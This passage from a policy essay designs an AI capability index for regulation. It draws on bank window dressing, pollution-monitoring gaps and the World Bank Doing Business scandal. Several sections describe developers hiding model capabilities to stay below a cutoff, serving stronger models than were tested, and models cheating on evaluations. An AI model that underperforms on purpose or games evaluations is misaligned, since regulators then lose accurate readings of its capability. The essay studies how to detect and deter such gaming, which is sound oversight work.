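Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, looked for year-end window dressing among 97 euro area banks between 2014 and 2017. Official scores exist only for year-ends, so they estimated quarterly scores from eight of the indicators. The scores of the eight G-SIBs fell by an average of 11.6 points in the last quarter of the year, compared with 3.4 for other banks required to report their indicators and 0.3 for the rest.

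Some countries also base bank levies on year-end figures, which might explain part of the drop. But levies don't explain why reporting banks close to a bucket boundary cut their scores by about eight points more than other reporting banks.

Garcia and colleagues used data on 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020 and matched ten indicators. They found a larger average drop for G-SIBs, of nearly 20 points, and some G-SIBs' scores fell by more than 70. Without these reductions, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements, because three would have joined the G-SIB list and ten would have been in a higher bucket in at least one year. The estimated capital relief exceeded €31 billion. Some G-SIBs already faced a national surcharge at least as high as the global one, so a lower score would not have reduced the surcharge they faced. These banks behaved much like other reporting banks, which is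 fairly good evidence that the global surcharge caused the extra score reductions at the other G-SIBs.

American banks relied mainly on one indicator. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, compared the eight American G-SIBs with 20 other large banks. In the fourth quarter, the G-SIBs' privately traded derivatives fell by 13.4% relative to the other banks'. No other indicator showed a statistically significant change. They also checked interest-rate contracts back to 1996 for older seasonal habits, and found that the extra year-end drop appeared after the surcharge began.

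The index counts derivatives by *notional amount*, the sum on which the payments are calculated. Banks can game the index by quickly lowering this amount through "compression", a lawful practice that replaces contracts that largely cancel out with smaller ones. For example, a bank might pay a fixed rate on $100 million under one contract and receive the same rate on $90 million under another. Replacing both with a single $10 million contract cuts its notional amount from $190 million to $10 million without changing its market risk.

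Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found in a global sample that G-SIBs cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. Migueis and Peirce (2025) examined whether banks' activities grew more slowly near a surcharge threshold and found only limited signs that G-SIBs were managing their activities to avoid higher surcharges. These results are compatible, because banks may be changing their December figures much more than their business, while a regulator wants them to change the business.

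The bank index has another weakness that an AI index could easily avoid. Each bank's score is its share of a total, so when one bank lowers its figure, the other banks' scores rise. Naylor et al. (2024) warn that window dressing by a few banks can affect all the banks' capital requirements. If an AI regulator set its cutoff relative to other current models, a developer that hid its model's abilities could push an honest rival's model over it.

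### Averaging over the year

Regulators can average readings over the year, which removes most of the benefit of a brief reduction. If a bank cuts its exposures from 100 to 80 only on the last day of the year, its year-end reading falls by 20%. An average of four quarter-ends falls by 5%, one of twelve month-ends by 1.7% and a daily average by about 0.05%. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2021) found in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* that the indicators American banks already reported as averages did not drop at year-end.

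The Basel Committee has proposed reforms after its own research attributed about half of the year-end contractions at global systemically important banks to window dressing, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Retail Banker International reports that the Committee prefers daily averages to monthly or quarterly ones.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, would average certain indicators that banks currently measure on a single date. It would also shrink the steps in the surcharge from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), so crossing a boundary would change a bank's surcharge by a fifth as much. The package would loosen requirements as well as tighten them, with the average surcharge expected to fall from 2.7% to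 2.3%, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). On 1 December 2026, more than seven years after Behn and colleagues published their results, the rule was still not final. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that day that the Fed was preparing to complete it.

Averaging would not stop a bank from compressing its derivatives all year, which would lower its average without changing its market risk. The designer would therefore need a better indicator as well as a better measurement schedule.

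Averaging also works less well for AI than for banking, because a new version can raise a model's capability overnight. If a model's index jumps from 58 to 66, a four-quarter average will not reach 62 until the second quarterly reading at the new level. Using the highest reading of the year would avoid this delay, and a developer could not lower it by suppressing a few results. But measurement error tends to inflate the highest reading. With an error of 1.4 points, the highest of twelve monthly readings would on average be 2.3 points above the true level, so the designer would have to raise the cutoff or accept more false alarms.

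### Monitoring on a published schedule

A polluter can also pollute less only on the days when it is monitored. Many American air-monitoring sites measure small particles only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days at 1,193 sites.

The satellite detected an average of 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap did not appear at sites with daily monitoring. It closed when a site monitored one day in six shut down, although the weather and the working week still affected the air there in the same way. The gap exceeded 7% in places and months where an accurate reading mattered most, when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard. It disappeared when the previous month's pollution had been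 far below the standard.

Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions, since they suffer if their county fails the standard. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less, on a monitored day. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories. These factories usually have spare capacity and can probably move production to another day more easily than power plants.

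Zou considers random monitoring dates, but notes that short notice is difficult because the filters need a lot of manual work. A secret calendar drawn up in advance might leak to local polluters. Monitoring more often is easier, and the gap at sites monitored every third day was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day, so the regulator gets six times as many readings for about twice the money.

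Whoever controls the equipment can still game frequent monitoring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of monitors with strategic shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. A developer that runs its own continuous tests could also pause them strategically, so a law should require it to explain gaps in the record.

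### When to test an AI model

If a regulator tests a model only at release, the developer knows when the test will happen. It can submit one version and later serve another, or let the model use more computation and tools after the test. It may also have used a more capable model internally for months before releasing anything. The regulator would miss all of this even if the test results were accurate.

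Scheduled tests still have advantages. Developers can plan for them, and slow work such as laboratory trials needs preparation. Tests before release are also essential for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back copies people have downloaded.

Unannounced tests can reveal changes a developer makes between scheduled tests. Suppose a developer runs a stronger version than the one it submitted on a fraction $f$ of days. If the regulator tests on $n$ random days, the chance that at least one test catches the stronger version is $1-(1-f)^n$. With six tests a year, this chance is 98% if the stronger version runs on half of all days, but only 47% if it runs on a tenth of them. The regulator can test a public model through an ordinary customer account. To test an internal model, it would need access to the company's systems at short notice, which is a greater burden and a security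 risk.

Continuous testing leaves the fewest gaps, but every test is another chance for a false alarm. If each monthly check wrongly flags 5% of honest models, an honest developer has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two alarms in a row would make false ones rare, but would delay a real warning by a month. A sensible compromise is to schedule the slow, expensive tests and repeat a few cheap ones without notice.

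### How large the consequence should be

Developers have much less reason to avoid mandatory testing than a ban on release. In the worked index, a developer facing a test that costs 5 gains from hiding only if its score is no more than 1.2 points above the cutoff. For a ban that costs 500, the limit is 11.9 points. A more severe consequence can therefore lead to more missed warnings.

The size of the consequence also affects where a regulator can sensibly put the cutoff. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would do society 500 units of harm, and that either a test or a ban would prevent it. If an unnecessary test does 5 units of harm and an unnecessary ban does 500, testing is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds about 1%, while a ban is worthwhile only when it exceeds 50%. But a test prevents nothing by itself, so the regulator still needs the power to restrict a model when the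 results are bad.

A penalty for false readings works only to the extent that the regulator can detect and prove them. With the cyber test as an outside anchor, the cheapest attack on the worked index costs 42.0, so a developer that uses it to avoid a duty of 50 gains 8. The anchored alarm catches this attack 27% of the time. If investigators could prove half of those cases, a penalty of about 60 would remove the expected gain. If they could prove only a tenth, the penalty would have to be about 300. Punishing every developer that set off the alarm would be simpler, but it would also penalise 5% of honest developers.

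A trigger that cannot be reversed gives developers more reason to hide. If a duty costing 50 a year lasted five years without review, it would cost 250 in total, and hiding would be worthwhile up to 8.4 points above the cutoff. Officials would also hesitate to act on an ambiguous reading, because they could not correct a mistake.

Regular reviews help with both problems, but they give developers more chances to get a lucky low score. With an error of 1.4 points, a model whose true score is 63 has a 24% chance of scoring below 62 on one test and a 67% chance of doing so at least once in four. A regulator could impose the duty at 62 but lift it only below 60, a score the same model would get in fewer than 2% of tests. The American bank surcharge has the opposite bias because decreases take effect sooner than increases, as Berry and colleagues explain. A bank therefore benefits from a low December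 reading sooner than it pays for a high one.

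## Auditing the index and protecting its compilers

Once the index is in force, the regulator needs to check whether developers have learned to game it. The easiest check is to look for readings bunched below the cutoff, because the regulator already has the readings. Comparing components requires records from before the regulator announced the trigger, and retesting models requires staff and computing. Searching the benchmarks for bad questions probably takes the most expert labour. It makes sense to run the checks in that order, although the first is the weakest.

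### Looking for bunching

If developers are honest, about as many models should score just below a cutoff of 62 as just above it, after allowing for any general slope in the distribution. In a bunching test, the regulator estimates that slope from scores further away, then checks whether too many models lie just below the cutoff and too few just above. The regulator can run the same test at 55 or 70, where no duty begins, to see how often chance produces a similar pattern.

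An index that covered 40 models a year, spread evenly over 40 points, would have about six within three points of the cutoff. If an honestly scored model is equally likely to fall on either side, five or more of the six will be below the cutoff 11% of the time by chance. Only six out of six, which has a 1.6% chance, would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If developers get half of the models that belong above the cutoff to score below it, each of the six has a 75% chance of being below. All six will be below only 18% of the time, so the test would usually miss the gaming. With 60 models near the cutoff, it would detect the same behaviour more than 99% of the time.

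Even these figures are optimistic, because models from the same developer are not independent. If the six models came from three developers, and each developer used one testing policy for both of its models, all six would fall below the cutoff by chance one time in eight. By comparison, the studies of window dressing covered up to 166 banks over several years, and the air-pollution study covered 1,193 monitoring sites. Pooling several years of AI results would help a little, but the typical score changes so quickly that last year's distribution is a poor guide to this year's.

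A cluster below the cutoff doesn't prove gaming. A developer might have trained a smaller model to avoid the duty, and the regulator may be content with that because the model really is less capable. A cluster is a reason to examine the models in it, but regulators shouldn't take the absence of one as reassurance.

### Comparing components and retesting models

In the worked index, the easiest attack lowers the coding score by 6.9 points but the general knowledge score by only 2.3, because coding has three times the weight. If coding scores drop by 4.6 points relative to general knowledge after the regulator announces the trigger, gaming is a plausible explanation. The comparison should start from the announcement because developers can begin gaming the index before the law takes effect.

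This check is more useful when averaged over several models. If each score has a random error of 3 points, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.2 points for a single model. The change in the average gap from ten earlier models to ten later ones has a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. If developers gamed all ten later models, the average gap would shift by 2.4 standard deviations, which is fairly strong evidence. If they gamed three, it would shift by 1.4 points, and the regulator would probably miss it.

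Customers might also have lost interest in coding, so the regulator needs a comparison group, such as models far below the cutoff, whose developers have no reason to game the index. A shift that appears only near the cutoff is harder to explain without gaming. But the check conflicts with one of the defences. If the weights are proportional to the cost figures, the cheapest attack lowers every component's score equally, regardless of its weight.

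Because there are few models, a regulator can retest every one near the cutoff. Suppose an outside team uses its own harness to test a model whose developer has hidden 3.25 index points. The developer's reading and the team's each have a random error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.0. With a 5% rate of false alarms, one retest detects the gap about half the time, and the average of four retests detects it about two thirds of the time. The regulator should also retest a few randomly chosen models further below the cutoff, or developers will aim below the range it checks.

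### Finding flawed and leaked questions

Retesting can't reveal a fault in the benchmark itself. Before abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 of its 500 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never specified. One test rejected any solution that lacked a function with a particular name, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In one case, the description covered one bug and the tests covered three.

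About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were flawed, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly have scored above 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A regulator might have concluded that progress was slowing, when scores were levelling off partly because few fair problems were left to solve. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 tended to fail.

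OpenAI suspected that benchmark problems had leaked when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. It had GPT-5 question an OpenAI, an Anthropic and a Google model about every problem in the benchmark, changing its approach over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked that it had not given too much away in the strongest examples. This method shows that a model has seen a question, but not how much that raised its score.

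OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. If that is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes. The engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so an audit by agents alone would have missed many of these cases.

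OpenAI was also a competitor on both benchmarks. It reported a leak in its own model and publicly retracted its own advice, which suggests good faith. But an audit can favour the auditor by accident. Suppose two models each solve 450 of 500 problems, and each fails a different 50 because of unfair tests. If the first model's developer audits only its own model's failures and the compiler deletes those 50 problems, the first model's score rises from 90% to 100%, while its rival's falls to 89%. A regulator should therefore sample the failures of several developers' models, along with some problems that they all pass, and appoint reviewers who have no model being scored. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, argue that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test.

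### Replacing a component

When a benchmark fails, the compiler has to replace it without making the index jump. Suppose a model scored 70 on the old coding test and scores 45 on a harder replacement. If the test has a weight of 0.30, the switch alone would lower the model's index by 7.5 points.

The remedy is to run both tests on the same models for a while. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on the old test and 30, 45 and 60 on the new one, the compiler can convert new scores to the old scale with

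$$\text{old} = 40 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{new}.$$

A later model that scores 51 on the new test then counts as 74. Real scores won't lie exactly on a line. If both tests have random errors of 3 points, a conversion based on three models would be uncertain by about 2 coding points, or 0.6 index points. Using ten models would reduce the uncertainty to 0.3 index points.

Ho and colleagues, who link benchmarks in a similar way, warn that the newest ones probably look harder than they are because few models have done well on them yet. The overlap should therefore last until several models score in the middle of the new test's range.

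An overlap can also carry old faults forward. If leaked answers had added ten points to every score on the old test, the conversion would add the same ten points to every future model's score. The compiler should link the tests using only sound questions, or models that predate the leak. Developers could also game the overlap by using their best harnesses on the new test during that period. If this raised all three scores by 6 points, the new test would look easier. The later model's 51 would count as 70 instead of 74, and its index would be 1.2 points lower.

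Developers also have reason to lobby over which test comes next. A developer that wants to stay below a cutoff might recommend a new benchmark because its own model does badly on it, while publicly praising the benchmark's realism. There is no sign that OpenAI had such a motive for recommending SWE-bench Pro, but a regulator that had followed its advice in February would have needed another coding test by July. The compiler can limit lobbying by publishing its criteria for replacing a test before anyone knows which developers would benefit. The World Bank's *Development of B-READY Project*, which describes an index of business conditions, gives reasons of this kind for dropping categories, including scores that hardly vary, too few informed answers and redundant questions.

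### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank had good reason to be careful. In 2020, staff reported that people inside the Bank had altered the data in its previous index, *Doing Business*, which ranked 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) report in an outside review, also titled *Doing Business*, that the Bank had used the index to help justify or design projects worth $15.5 billion in loans. Some governments made minor technical changes just to improve their rank.

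The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes changes affecting four countries.

| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three data points, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes | Ranked 78th instead of 85th |
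| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | An extra point for its treatment of debts, and less time to comply with a sales tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | A matching tax change, because its system was similar | Same rank |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Reforms in three areas left out | Fell off the list of top improvers |

The Chinese case shows how a compiler under pressure can find the number that is easiest to change. In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about their rank. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Another option, counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, would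 have helped other countries as well. The team's leaders finally looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere.

Machen and colleagues found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes, but concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov had pressed for specific ones. Djankov denied having any role in the revision, and Georgieva denied asking him to take one. She also rejected the findings, according to Associated Press' *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021).

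AI measurements leave similar room for manipulation. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A compiler whose director wanted a particular answer could defend either method, so the rule for counting cheating has to be written down before the results arrive.

The timing of a change to an index matters even when the change is sound. The *Doing Business* team had planned to revise its investor-protection indicator in a later edition, after consulting governments. When Djankov learned that the revision would lower Azerbaijan's score, he brought it into the 2020 edition within weeks. He maintained that it made the report more accurate, and the Bank's managers later called it technically sound. Staff believed it broke the Bank's policy, but none could produce a written rule.

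The Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight admitted doing so, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). The auditors also examined 112 changes that the team had made after circulating drafts of three editions within the Bank. Nine of the changes lacked an adequate written reason, and they were the same nine that staff had reported as irregular. Five irregular changes had passed the team's usual three-stage review, presumably because reviewers who fear a superior are unlikely to block changes that superior wants. An outsider who read the log of late changes could have found all nine.

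The Bank had another conflict of interest. Saudi Arabia was paying it for advice, some of it on matters that the index measured, so a better rank would make the advice look worthwhile. The outside reviewers also heard that several governments had pressured the local lawyers and accountants who supplied the data, according to NDTV.

In December 2020, the World Bank announced corrections to the index and still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020). Nine months later, it ended the index, citing its reviews, its audits and the investigation (World Bank, 2021). Alfaro and colleagues had wanted to keep the data but drop the overall score and the rankings, because the weights were arbitrary and a single ranking invited interference. In 2013, a panel had already recommended dropping the overall ranking.

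The successor, *Business Ready*, has no overall score. It sorts countries into five equal groups on each of three broad measures and ten topics, according to the World Bank's *More about us*. The Bank publishes the detailed data with tools for recalculating the results, records changes to the data, and has placed ethics staff in the team. Governments can fill in the questionnaires, but the Bank uses their answers only to check those of private experts. Critics writing in *From Doing Business to B-READY* fear that the new index will repeat many of its predecessor's flaws. The five groups also create new boundaries, so a country just outside the top group can still gain from a small change.

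An AI regulator could adopt the audit trail and the published calculations, but it should show the test questions only to an outside auditor, in confidence. It could also lock the scores before the staff who settle disputes learn which model was scored. Dropping the overall number is harder, because someone has to decide whether a legal duty applies.

### Who pays for benchmarks and evaluations

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. It disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was holding back a set of problems OpenAI had not seen. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the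 agreement, but the late disclosure gave outsiders a reason to doubt the score, even though it may have been legitimate.

Google DeepMind's funding of the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index is less troubling, because it is disclosed on the paper's first page. Competitors can check the arithmetic by rerunning the published code. They would find it harder to tell whether a funder had influenced the choice of benchmarks, though nothing suggests that Google DeepMind did.

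Outside evaluators often depend on the companies they test for contracts and access. California state assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says they have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Developers would benefit from shopping for a low result even if every evaluator were honest. If three evaluators measured the worked index, each with an error of 1.4 points, the lowest result would average 1.2 points below the true level.

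### Safeguards proposed in 2026

California has begun to regulate evaluators. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the most advanced developers should have to let evaluators work inside their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A regulator could use the registry to see which evaluators it could hire, but registration alone would not stop an evaluator from worrying about its next contract.

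More than 200 researchers and evaluators addressed this worry more directly in a signed letter. They want evaluators to have full control over what they publish and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Having several groups would help only if all of them published their results, because otherwise the company could still choose the most convenient results.

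Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then be less likely to lose work for writing a harsh report. But the fund's managers would decide who got the work, so developers would have reason to lobby them instead.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and the industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Some of the authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and could gain business from such a system, but the proposals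 would also constrain those organisations. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible. Even a fully independent auditor would therefore have to trust some of what a developer tells it.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is critical of compulsory audits. He argues that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that auditors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both could be right about different companies. For a warning index, O'Shaughnessy's concern is less serious than Bauer-Kahan's, because a regulator that needs an accurate reading can specify the harness,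 the number of runs and the records it wants, and a developer that did only the minimum would still supply them.
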